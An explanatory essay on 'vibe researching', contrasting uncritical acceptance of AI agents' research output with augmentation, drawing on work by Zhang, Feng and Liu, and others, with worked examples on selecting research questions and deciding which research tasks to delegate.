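# Uncritical delegation of research to AI assistants, and how it differs from augmentation

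## What is vibe researching, and how does it differ from augmentation?

Vibe researching means directing AI agents in plain language to carry out research. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as search, files and code. A researcher may type a few sentences about a question and, some hours later, receive a literature review, a statistical analysis and a draft paper. The term dates from 2025, and people who use the term disagree about whether the researcher must check what the agents produce.

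The disagreement matters because two different practices can look alike from outside. In augmentation, the researcher uses AI but still judges the options, makes the choices and can defend the result. In uncritical delegation, the researcher accepts an AI system's output without any check that could have shown it to be wrong or poor. Both involve handing work to AI, often the same work to the same system.

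### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot in its simplest form answers one query and stops. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, describes it as having no memory across exchanges, no access to files and no way to run code. The user must copy out the answer, decide what to do with it and type the next question, so a project advances only when the user takes the next step. An agent, given a single instruction, can search databases for papers, save notes to disk, write and run an analysis in R or Python, start other agents on separate parts of the job, and draft a manuscript around the results. Zhang, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, most emphasizes that the agent carries what it gathered in the literature review into the analysis, and the analysis into the draft.

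Many products sold as chatbots now also search the web and run code, so the difference between a chatbot user and an "agentic scientist" lies more in how they work than in which product they use. In Monperrus's *Agentic scientist*, a chatbot user asks a question and pastes the answer somewhere, a paragraph or a snippet at a time, while an agentic scientist hands over an entire experiment or replication and reviews the changes at checkpoints.

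Researchers have handed work to machines for decades. According to Zhang's history, they began using statistical packages for calculation in the 1970s, web scraping and online databases for much of their data collection in the 2000s, and machine learning to sort large bodies of text in the 2010s. Each time, the researcher kept the design, the theory and the interpretation. Zhang argues that since about 2024 machines have also been taking on multi-step reasoning, and it is an open question what stays with the researcher. In *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Google DeepMind expects that agents may next propose hypotheses, design experiments and discover algorithms, and regards validating these ideas as the biggest problem for policymakers and funders.

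Zhang's own example is scholar-skill, an add-on that Zhang built for Claude Code, a command-line program from the AI company Anthropic. Its 26 specialised skills cover work from forming a research question to simulated peer review, including causal diagrams, regressions and drafting. Where data are available, the system runs every analysis itself and writes the results into the manuscript. Zhang puts the cost of a full run at five to fifteen dollars.

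### How the term moved from programming to research

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described a new habit, "vibe coding", in a short post (reproduced in full in Willison, 2025). The programmer tells a language model what the program should do, presses "Accept All", and stops reading the diffs, which show the changed lines. Karpathy pasted error messages into the chat without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he understood, which he thought tolerable for throwaway weekend projects.

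Leaving the code unread was therefore part of the original meaning of vibe coding. Karpathy still had a crude check, which was to run the program and see whether it worked. Research often lacks even that, because a badly specified regression still runs and produces a normal-looking table.

The phrase had spread to research by the summer. Gorelik (2025), in *How Sausages Are Made (and How a Vibe Research Was Born)*, used it on 24 July for a paper that had grown out of a debate about reasoning models. Zhang correctly cites a later and more prominent use, in a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The episode, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025), *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, appeared on 25 September, and its blurb describes vibe researching as what may come after vibe coding.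 In the transcript, one of the two guests recalls meeting high-school students for whom vibe coding was the normal way to program, and adds that "the future hopefully will be vibe researching".

The speaker voiced that hope in passing and did not define the phrase. Elsewhere in the conversation, OpenAI's stated goal is an automated researcher that discovers new ideas by itself, which goes well beyond a person directing agents. Later writers gave the phrase different meanings. The economist Joshua Gans, for instance, applied it in *Reflections on Vibe Researching* to using AI from the start of a project through to publication.

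### Zhang's two researchers

Zhang describes scholar-skill as a research assistant, not an autonomous research engine. Each skill produces options, such as candidate framings, alternative designs or draft prose, which the researcher must evaluate, choose from and often revise. In Zhang's example, a researcher who has the system generate five candidate research questions and picks the most theoretically interesting one is augmented. Zhang calls accepting the first suggestion without evaluating it vibe researching "in its most problematic form".

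Both users used the same software and may have typed the same request. If the first question on the list is also the best, they study the same thing, and a reader of the two finished papers could not tell which author had thought about the choice. But if the first question is a poor one, the researcher who compared all five might drop it, while the other would build a study on it.

However, scholar-skill does some evaluating of its own. Before the researcher commits to a question, five agents playing a theorist, a methodologist, a domain expert, a journal editor and a devil's advocate rate the candidates, and another agent merges the ratings into a scorecard. A user who takes the first suggestion may therefore be taking one that has already been through a kind of review. Zhang still holds that the system's checks supplement human oversight and never replace it, and that choosing a question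 is among the tasks that depend most on tacit knowledge, which an expert uses but cannot fully put into words.

Zhang built the system but reports no study of how people use it. The two researchers in this contrast are therefore illustrations, and the paper gives no evidence of how many real users resemble either one.

Zhang's use of the term "vibe researching" also shifts. The phrase "most problematic form" implies that there are better ones, and the paper ends with five principles for *responsible* vibe researching. One tells researchers to review all AI-generated code, analysis and prose before publishing, and to run the code themselves. Another reserves the research question and the theoretical contribution for the researcher. Someone who followed these principles would pass Zhang's own test for augmentation while still vibe researching.

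### Feng and Liu's narrower definition

Feng and Liu (2026), two computer scientists at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, include checking in their definition of vibe researching. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, they describe it as a way of doing research in which a person provides high-level direction, creative intuition and critical evaluation, while agents built on language models do the labour-intensive parts. They argue that Karpathy's "accept all" approach does not suit science because a flawed research claim can mislead a whole field, which is far more serious than losing an afternoon to a buggy prototype. In their account, the researcher reviews the agents' work, sends it back when it falls short, and must be able to defend every conclusion.

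A definition this broad might seem to take in anyone who has asked a language model for help with a paper. Feng and Liu therefore set three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Multi-step delegation.** The researcher hands over a task that needs several actions, such as planning, retrieval, computation and synthesis. Finding related work, summarising the five most relevant papers and looking for a consensus on method qualifies. Rephrasing a sentence does not.
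- **Autonomy between checkpoints.** The agent makes the local decisions by itself, and the researcher inspects the work at intervals, for example after retrieval or after analysis. Someone who approves each small operation is using the agent as a typing aid.
- **Plain-language instruction.** The request in ordinary language remains the authoritative statement of what the researcher wants, and the agent works out the concrete steps. If the researcher must first write a script or formal pipeline, the work counts as tool-assisted research, even when a language model helped to write the script.

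Feng and Liu give a clear case on each side. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to rephrase a paragraph and copies in the result fails the first condition. Another researcher tells a group of agents to survey recent work on a machine-learning technique, pick the three most promising approaches, reimplement them on an in-house benchmark and return a comparison table. This meets all three conditions, provided that the researcher inspects the checkpoints. Feng and Liu concede that there is a continuum between the two cases. An agent that drafts a related-work section and finds its own citations falls somewhere between them.

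At the other end lies what they call auto research, in which software runs the project from goal to finished paper. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and simulates the peer review for under fifteen dollars a paper. Auto research and vibe researching rest on the same technology, including teams of agents, memory, planning and tool use. Feng and Liu locate the difference in who directs the work, and they divide the labour roughly like this:

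| | Tool-assisted research | Vibe researching | Auto research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the next step | Researcher | Researcher | Coordinating agent or fixed pipeline |
| Analyses the data | Researcher, with tools | Agent, under the researcher's direction | AI system |
| Writes the text | Researcher | Agent, with the researcher editing | AI system |
| Controls quality | Researcher | Researcher | AI system, or nobody |
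| Answers for the result | Researcher | Researcher | Unclear |

Feng and Liu admit that keeping a person in charge slows the work down, but they expect it to protect better against errors that compound, such as a faulty experimental set-up that nobody notices until the paper depends on it. They call this a bet that reliability matters more than throughput in science, "at least for now". They present their framework as conceptual, without experimental validation.

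### One label, two practices

The three conditions distinguish vibe researching from ordinary tool use better than they distinguish careful work from careless work. The second condition mentions inspection, but a researcher can glance at a checkpoint and move on. Two researchers might use the same tool and prompt to request the comparison table described earlier, and perhaps get the same table. One opens the papers behind the three chosen approaches, asks why the agents passed over a fourth, and compares one reimplemented result with the figure its inventors published. The other sees that the table looks complete and pastes it into the draft. On Feng and Liu's definition, the second researcher has stopped vibe researching and drifted towards auto research with nobody controlling quality, although the paper will still carry a human's name. In Zhang's usage, the second researcher is the worst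 example of vibe researching. A reader who learns that a paper was "vibe researched" can therefore infer that agents did much of the work, but not whether anyone checked it.

Other uses of "vibe" are similar. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used text prompts to run the project described in Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, but he found that judging the results required expert knowledge.

Programmers had already had this argument. Within weeks of Karpathy's post, Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were stretching the term to cover all programming with AI. He wrote that if a developer has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, that is software development, regardless of who or what typed it. By February 2026, Osmani (2026) was complaining in *Agentic Engineering* that people used "vibe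 coding" for both weekend hacks and disciplined work under human oversight. That same month, Karpathy proposed calling the supervised kind "agentic engineering", in a post that TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* reproduces.

Even Willison, who had argued for distinguishing vibe coding from agentic engineering, found the two hard to keep apart in practice. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, including production code. The agents had become reliable at routine jobs, and Willison had begun to treat them like another team in a large company, whose code one reads only when something breaks. The comparison made Willison uneasy because, unlike a team, a coding agent has no reputation to lose. Willison also saw a risk that each correct piece of unreviewed code makes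 it easier to trust the agent when it is wrong.

Psychologists who study how people work with machines have two terms for what can go wrong here. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is giving automated advice more weight than contrary evidence, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and report them in experts as well as novices. Light checking is not necessarily a sign of either. Whether Willison's amounts to complacency depends on how often the agents get that kind of code wrong and how much a bug would harm the people who use it.

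## What counts as evaluating, selecting and revising?

Zhang asks researchers to evaluate, select and often revise what an AI system offers, but does not define the three verbs. A researcher can do each of these superficially. Someone who has skimmed a page can sincerely claim to have evaluated it, and someone who took the best-sounding of five suggestions has, in a sense, selected one. For the verbs to distinguish augmentation from uncritical delegation, each needs a test that a researcher could fail.

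The tests can be applied to a case from economics. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system of seven agents that turns a dataset into a draft paper in about 20 to 25 minutes. The system stops at two decision gates until a person approves or rejects the work so far. At the first gate, the researcher chooses a research question. In the published case study, which used a long-running Chinese health and nutrition survey, the system offered eight questions. The researcher chose the top-ranked one, about whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women in China.

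### Evaluating

Evaluating an output means looking for evidence that could count against it. A researcher who looks and finds nothing wrong has still evaluated it. Skimming doesn't count as evaluation, because a fluent page looks fine whether or not its claims are true. Feeling that one has checked carefully is also a poor guide to how many errors one has caught.

The question about rural women reads smoothly, but two quick checks could count against it. The first is to ask which men the study compares these women with, since a gender gap is a difference between men and women. The second is to count how many people in the survey gained any education between one wave and the next. The main regression relied on changes within the same person over time, and most adults have finished their schooling. If very few people gained any education, the regression has little variation from which to estimate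 an effect. Either check might rule out the question or force a different design, and both can be done before the paper is written. In the case study, the system's reviewing agent raised doubts about reverse causality and about whether the design could identify an effect, but only after another agent had written the first draft.

Careful reading alone can be a weak form of evaluation. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 natural language processing researchers each carry out one idea, which took 103 hours on average. A language model had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects on ten-point scales. Compared with earlier ratings of the ideas alone, the AI ideas scored 1.0 to 2.0 points lower on all four measures. The human ideas scored almost the same for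 novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and 0.6 points lower overall.

The earlier reviewers had often assumed the method would work. For example, one found an idea exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. In most cases, ratings from before and after the experiments correlated weakly. All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the drop may be different in other fields or with newer systems. The tendency to assume success seems likely to be more general.

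### Selecting

Selecting means comparing real alternatives on stated grounds, with the option of rejecting them all. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, where reasons decide between the options, from picking, where the person is indifferent and takes one. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* gives grocery shopping as an everyday example of picking. Ullmann-Margalit defined picking by evenly balanced reasons and allowed that it can also occur in weighty matters. According to *The Concept of Picking*, picking is as legitimate as choosing once reasons have run out.

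A researcher who compares five questions, finds two equally promising and tosses a coin to choose between them has still evaluated the options and selected one. Picking an option before looking for reasons, usually because it sounds best, is only a pretence of evaluation. Impressive presentation can mislead specialists too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two methods would perform better, and the experts were often wrong when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

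Stated grounds are reasons that someone else could dispute. For example, if a researcher chooses a question because "the survey covers the years before and after the reform, and the other four questions have no such comparison," a colleague could show that this is false, but they couldn't dispute "it seemed the most interesting."

The alternatives must also differ in substance, since five phrasings of one question amount to one option. The researcher must be free to reject them all, as HLER's users can by asking for a new round under different constraints. Lists with no good option may be common. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated only 24.9% of the AI ideas prepared for them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. If each idea independently had that chance of a high rating, about 24% of five-idea lists would contain no highly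 rated idea (0.751⁵). That share would be higher if the ideas on a list resembled one another.

Accepting the machine's top choice can be reasonable. Zhu and Wang do not report why the researcher in their case study agreed with the ranking, and the reasons may have been good. But a ranking can have little basis. *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025) describes a run in which a committee of three models cut five candidate questions to three. The top two questions on the final list both had a priority score of 0.88. A user who took the first question without looking further would have accepted the models' choice between two equally scored questions.

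### A worked example

A small calculation with invented conditions illustrates what selecting can add. Its results are not measurements of real researchers.

Suppose that a system offers *n* independent options whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. A researcher rates them all and takes the one with the highest rating. The ratings correlate with true quality at *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect judgement. The expected gain over taking an option at random is then:

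expected gain = *r* × *m* × *s*

Here *m* is the expected value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five options. The top-rated of five options is therefore rated, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Ratings are partly noise, so on average the option's real quality exceeds the mean by only the fraction *r* of that amount.

| Options | *m* | Gain at *r* = 0 | Gain at *r* = 0.3 | Gain at *r* = 0.7 |
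|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.17*s* | 0.39*s* |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0 | 0.35*s* | 0.81*s* |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.46*s* | 1.08*s* |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0 | 0.56*s* | 1.31*s* |

At *r* = 0, the researcher gains nothing, even after reading all five options carefully. Better judgement also raises the gain more than a longer list does. Doubling *r* doubles the gain, while going from five options to ten raises it by about a third. Doubling the gain by adding options would take a list of about sixty.

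The gain shrinks if the options tend to be good or bad together. When their qualities correlate at 0.75, the spread within a set falls to *s* × √(1 − 0.75), or half of *s*, and the gain halves. A judge with *r* = 0.7, now measured within the set, then gains 0.41*s* from five options instead of 0.81*s*. The gain also shrinks if the system lists its better ideas first, because the first option is then better than a random one.

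The chosen option can be better than average and still not be good enough. Suppose the average option is one standard deviation below the level at which a study is worth doing. With five independent options and *r* = 0.7, the chosen one still falls 0.19 standard deviations short on average, so the test has to allow "none of these" as an answer.

With two options, *r* = 0.3 corresponds to picking the better one about 60% of the time, and *r* = 0.7 to about 75%. Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 pairs of ideas from their own areas, with five researchers per pair. The majority vote picked the idea that had performed better on benchmarks 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The best researcher on each topic, identified afterwards from the same answers, reached 60%. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, so true skill could be somewhat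 higher, but the results don't support assuming *r* = 0.7. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), human re-ranking of AI ideas raised their mean novelty score from 5.64 to 5.81, about a tenth of a standard deviation above the machine's own ranking.

Specially trained models can do better at this narrow task. Wen and colleagues' system was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, and a small model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached 77.1% on a different set. A researcher who uses such a forecast can still meet the test for selecting if they know how accurate the model is on similar questions and state its answer as one of their reasons. A prediction about benchmark scores does not settle whether the question is worth asking.

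Researchers can often tell when their own judgement is unreliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the results of about 20% of experiments in the natural sciences. They were right on 5% of the questions they rated as impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and on 80% of those they rated as clearly answerable. The AI models tested showed no such pattern. A researcher who cannot rank five options has reason to run a pilot or look at the data before choosing.

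### What the machine puts on the menu

Good judgement helps less when the options are alike. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran the largest study so far of the ideas that models offer scientists. They took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle behind each, and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. The preprints' authors then rated a selection of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

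Models that answer without a separate reasoning stage gave closely similar hypotheses for the same paper, and models from the same company were no more alike than models from different ones. Asking a second company's chatbot may therefore add less variety than one would expect. Reasoning models gave a wider range of ideas. If similar ideas tend to be similarly good or bad, the narrower sets are the correlated case in the calculation above. The scientists saw more varied ideas than most users would, because Bao and colleagues sent each of them the five most distinct ones. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more varied ideas.

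A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect or no difference, for instance that a teaching method does not change exam results. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously, but their detailed results show only that every model proposed them even less often than human authors, who seldom did. Someone who just compares the options a model lists will probably never consider that the effect might be absent.

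The raters had their own bias towards ideas similar to theirs. Among ideas that a scientist rated as equally novel, feasible and probable, those closer to the scientist's own hypothesis were more likely to be adopted (a regression coefficient of 1.28). An increase of 0.1 in similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, raised the likelihood of adoption about as much as an extra 0.4 of a point on the nine-point scale for probability. This preference could partly reflect expertise, since the scientists presumably had reasons for their original hypotheses, but it could also lead them to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar. If scientists state their reasons for a choice, a colleague has a chance to judge whether it came from expertise or from a preference for the familiar.

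Zhu and Wang's log shows that a basic quality filter establishes little about a research question beyond its feasibility. Over 14 runs on three datasets, HLER generated 79 candidate questions. Two researchers judged 69 of them (87%) feasible, meaning that the required variables existed, the design suited the structure of the data, and the system's statistical methods could address the question. When the same model had not inspected the data first, only 34 of 82 questions (41%) passed, and the most common reason for failure was that a question required variables the dataset lacked.

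Inspecting the data is clearly useful, but Zhu and Wang caution that a feasible question need not be meaningful or novel. In Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), Zhu said the questions had passed in terms of form. The same article quotes an economics researcher who had read nearly all of the 200-odd AI-generated papers released by a University of Zurich team and thought very few of the topics were worth pursuing. This is one unnamed reader's opinion of a different system, but none of HLER's three feasibility checks could detect the problem it describes.

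A long list of feasible questions also tempts researchers to test many and report only the successes. If a researcher tested all 79 at the usual 5% threshold, about four would produce a significant result even if there were no real effects. Zhu and Wang call reporting only those results a form of automated p-hacking, which means searching through analyses until one looks significant. Researchers therefore have to set their grounds for selecting questions before they see the results. HLER keeps the rejected questions on file so that others can see how many there were.

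### Revising

A change counts as revision if it rests on a judgement about what the study compares, what it assumes, or how much it claims. In the question about rural women, replacing "reduce" with "narrow" is light editing, but adding men to the sample or claiming an association instead of an effect is revision. A researcher who has evaluated a paragraph and found it sound can leave it unchanged and still meet the test.

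In HLER, the average review score for clarity rose by 2.1 points out of ten between the first and final drafts, while the score for novelty rose by 0.3. The same underlying model wrote and scored the papers, so the scores are weak evidence of real quality, but Zhu and Wang expected this pattern. Repeated revision made the papers easier to read and hardly changed what they contributed. The score for identification, meaning how convincingly a study isolates cause and effect, rose by 1.4 points after agents had run extra analyses. Those changes were substantive, but a researcher who approved them without evaluating them would not have made the judgement behind them.

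Small edits can matter a great deal. One AI-generated idea in the study by Si and colleagues included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which an early reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, a change that would have taken up only a line or two in the proposal. A later reviewer objected that, without human ratings, it was hard to know whether the answers had improved.

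### Is choosing from a menu already a loss of authorship?

Someone who passes all three tests may still face the objection that whoever wrote the list of options made the most important decision. Zhang asks whether researchers who work this way are still authors or have become curators. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper with no new data, argues that people who keep returning to an AI system's framings gradually narrow their thinking to what the system would have produced anyway. Leaving the first ideas to AI is already common in experiments. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) reports that people contributed no ideas of their own at the generation stage in 46 of 61 studies.

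The usual reply is that researchers have always chosen among other people's suggestions. Doctoral students take topics from supervisors, and funders publish lists of questions they want answered. The 43 participants in the study by Si and colleagues worked on randomly assigned ideas, and several later turned the projects into their own papers. Si and colleagues let them take ownership of the projects but required them to disclose where the idea had come from. The chemist Ma Dongxin, quoted by Guangming Daily, compares AI to a well-read friend who is always available. Ma would not leave the choice of topic entirely to AI, but finds that even an answer that misses the point can help clarify the question.

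The reply works for individual authorship. A researcher who can explain why a question is better than the alternatives, including some the assistant never suggested, has as good a claim to it as a student has to a question suggested by a supervisor. But supervisors differ from one another, while one popular model may suggest much the same questions to thousands of people. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how a thousand ideas can each be novel compared with the literature, yet follow a handful of templates when read together. A researcher could not discover this from a single list, however well they chose from it.

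### Writing down one's own options first

One partial remedy is to list some options before looking at the AI's. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested this with 60 people recruited online, who had to think of arguments supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas before they could use it. Those who had it from the start produced fewer ideas, and their ideas were closer to the AI's. They also felt less ownership of their ideas and gave themselves less credit.

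The experiment is at best suggestive evidence about research. The greater similarity is partly a result of the design, since participants could not copy a suggestion before seeing it. The participants were also not experts, and they were defending a given claim, which is easier than finding a research question.

Studies of AI-assisted decisions support the same conclusion. In the "update" design of *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people decide first, then see the AI's suggestion and may change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people who gave their own judgement first relied less on wrong AI advice, though reopening a finished analysis takes extra effort. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, but are more likely to anchor on it, staying too close to the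 first answer they saw.

Writing first may not take much longer. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the group that wrote first took about 12 minutes on average, against just under 10 for the other group. A researcher who wrote three questions in advance would have alternatives to compare with the AI's top suggestion, and one of them could be a null hypothesis.

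## Which parts of a research project can be handed over?

Researchers don't have time to evaluate everything an agent produces as closely as the choice of a research question deserves, so they also have to decide which tasks to hand over. Zhang sorts individual tasks by two properties, and thinks it is a mistake to use the simpler method of dividing a project by stages, in which a person designs the study and agents analyse the data and write it up.

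### Zhang's two dimensions

Codifiability is the extent to which a task can be reduced to explicit steps. A literature search is highly codifiable because a researcher can specify which databases to query, which papers to include and what to extract from them. Developing a theory is hard to codify, since no known procedure reliably leads to a new idea.

The other property is how much tacit knowledge a task needs. Zhang's examples include knowing which questions a subfield regards as settled, what kinds of argument an editor favours, and whether leading scholars find a topic interesting or tired. Researchers learn this from years of conference conversations and rejected papers. Hardly anyone writes it down, so an AI system has little to learn it from.

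Zhang combines the two properties into four types of task:

| Type | Typical tasks | Automation potential | Tacit knowledge | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Running regressions, drawing graphs, scanning data for sensitive information | High | Low | Agent does it |
| Communication | Drafting prose, formatting, replying to reviewers | Medium to high | Medium | Agent drafts, researcher judges |
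| Planning | Choosing a way to isolate cause and effect, making ethical judgements | Medium | High | Agent offers options, researcher chooses |
| Formulation | Finding new questions, noticing that existing theories are inadequate | Low | Very high | Agent assists, researcher decides |

Zhang calls communication the "dangerous middle zone" because a draft can look good and still contain errors that only an expert would notice.

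Each stage of a project usually contains several types of task, some that can be delegated and some that the researcher should keep. A rule such as "design is human, analysis is AI" would therefore hand over some judgements that the researcher should make.

### One study, stage by stage

Suppose that a province introduces free childcare, and a researcher wants to know whether it led more mothers to take paid work. (The figures are invented.) Before the scheme, 50% of mothers in the province had jobs, and afterwards 58% did. In a neighbouring province without the scheme, the share rose from 48% to 52%. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the two changes:

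(58 − 50) − (52 − 48) = 4 percentage points

Subtracting the neighbour's change should remove whatever would have happened anyway. It does so only if employment in the first province would also have risen by 4 points without free childcare. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If a large employer opened there in the same year, and employment would have risen by 7 points regardless, the true effect of the scheme is 1 point. In general:

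estimate = true effect + (change the treated group would have had anyway − change in the untreated group)

The code returns 4 in both cases. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the province without the scheme, so a researcher can't tell from the output which case is real.

An agent can write that code. Zhang's system also handles harder versions, in which places adopt a policy at different times, and supplies a list of assumptions and diagnostic tests. The researcher can check the code by running it on made-up data that contain a known effect. But as Zhang says of the judgement about parallel trends, it "is not in the code". Applied to the childcare study, the scheme gives roughly this division:

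| Stage | Hand over | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Finding earlier studies of childcare and employment | Deciding whether another one is worth doing |
| Design | Listing possible comparison provinces | Choosing one that would have followed the same path |
| Data | Downloading, merging and cleaning the surveys | Deciding whether "employed" means the same thing in both provinces |
| Analysis | Running the regression and plotting earlier years | Judging whether parallel trends are credible |
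| Writing | Formatting tables, drafting the methods section | Deciding how strong a causal claim to make |

The plots in the fourth row help with the judgement next to them. If the two provinces had moved together for ten years, parallel trends would be more believable, although the plots wouldn't show an employer that arrived in the same year as the scheme. An agent searching local news might well find that employer before the researcher did, since its opening isn't tacit knowledge. The researcher therefore has to keep less than the table suggests, only the decision about whether the evidence is good enough to support an assumption that no data can confirm.

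### Where the scheme runs into trouble

Zhang acknowledges that the framework is based on scholar-skill alone, that no experiment has tested it, and that its four types simplify a continuum.

The two dimensions, codifiability and tacit knowledge, may amount to one. Automation potential falls down the list of types whenever the need for tacit knowledge rises, so the scheme has no place for a task that is easy to codify but needs a lot of tacit knowledge, or for one that is hard to codify but needs little. The scheme also ranks tasks by "automation potential", which codifiability was supposed to predict.

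Zhang's paper classifies some tasks differently in different places. It treats choosing a method for isolating cause and effect as a planning task, which requires a lot of tacit knowledge and must belong to the researcher. Yet its list of what to delegate describes "method selection & code" as highly codifiable and fit to hand over with oversight. The same list marks literature synthesis with an unqualified "Yes", although Zhang warns elsewhere that the AI does not know which findings are credible or which ones matter.

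The list's entry for theory generation is "No". Zhang argues that AI recombines existing frameworks and cannot make the conceptual leap that changes a field, or bring in an idea from a distant field in a surprising way. In March 2026, the month of Zhang's paper, the mathematician Terence Tao described the Riemann hypothesis in similar terms. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude.

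The proof doesn't directly refute Zhang, who was writing about social theory. Bernhard Riemann had already posed the question, and a theory of social inequality can't be proved the way a theorem can. The proof may not have required a leap either. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the underlying analysis automatically, so this is only an early impression.

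If it is right, though, experts had misjudged what the task required. A researcher who keeps a task because it seems to need originality could be making the same mistake. Nobody could have written out the steps for finding the proof, so the task's codifiability was low on Zhang's scale. The delegation still worked because a computer could check the result.

### Sorting tasks by how well one can check the result

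A rival principle follows from this, that a task can be delegated if checking the output is easy and reliable, or if an error would do little harm. Zhang partly relies on it already, giving verifiable outputs as one reason to delegate execution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

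A simple formula brings the parts of the principle together:

expected cost of delegating = *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *c* is the effort of checking, *p* is the chance that the output contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, and *L* is the harm from an error that gets through. The formula leaves out the effort of repairing the errors that the check finds.

Suppose cleaning the childcare data by hand would take six hours. An agent's script has a 20% chance of a serious error, a half-hour test catches 95% of these errors, and a missed error leads to 40 hours of rework. The expected time for delegating is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 40, or 0.9 hours, so delegating is clearly better.

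Suppose the agent also decides whether the parallel trends assumption holds. The researcher spends an hour reading its argument, which catches only 20% of wrong decisions, and publishing a wrong conclusion is as bad as losing 500 hours. With the same 20% error rate, the expected loss is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 500, or 81 hours. If a researcher instead spent ten hours on the question and was wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss would be 10 + 0.1 × 500, or 60 hours.

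The comparison depends on who makes fewer mistakes. If the agent were also wrong only 10% of the time, delegating would take 41 hours and the researcher should hand over the judgement, even with such a weak check. But that error rate is hard to know. A researcher can measure how often a script fails, because failures eventually come to light, but nobody learns for certain whether a verdict on parallel trends was right. Without a check, the researcher can't catch an individual error or find out how common such errors are.

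Published test scores are of limited help in deciding which parts to hand over. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, most benchmarks for research agents reward completing a task or giving a single accurate answer, and only a minority test whether the work is sound or reproducible.

The two ways of sorting tasks often agree, but not always:

| Task | By Zhang's dimensions | By ease of checking |
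|---|---|---|
| Running a regression | Delegate | Delegate, since made-up data can expose faulty code |
| Summarising a literature | Delegate | Check each claim against its source, but expect missing papers to be hard to spot |
| Proving a stated theorem | Keep | Delegate if a computer can check the proof |
| Judging parallel trends | Keep | Keep, unless there is good evidence that the agent judges better |
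| Choosing a research question | Keep, with AI help | Keep, since it may take years to learn whether the choice was good |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls how the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago: a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies the new statement". A computer can check each step without following the overall argument. People, and now AI systems, use the programming language Lean to write proofs in enough detail for this check.

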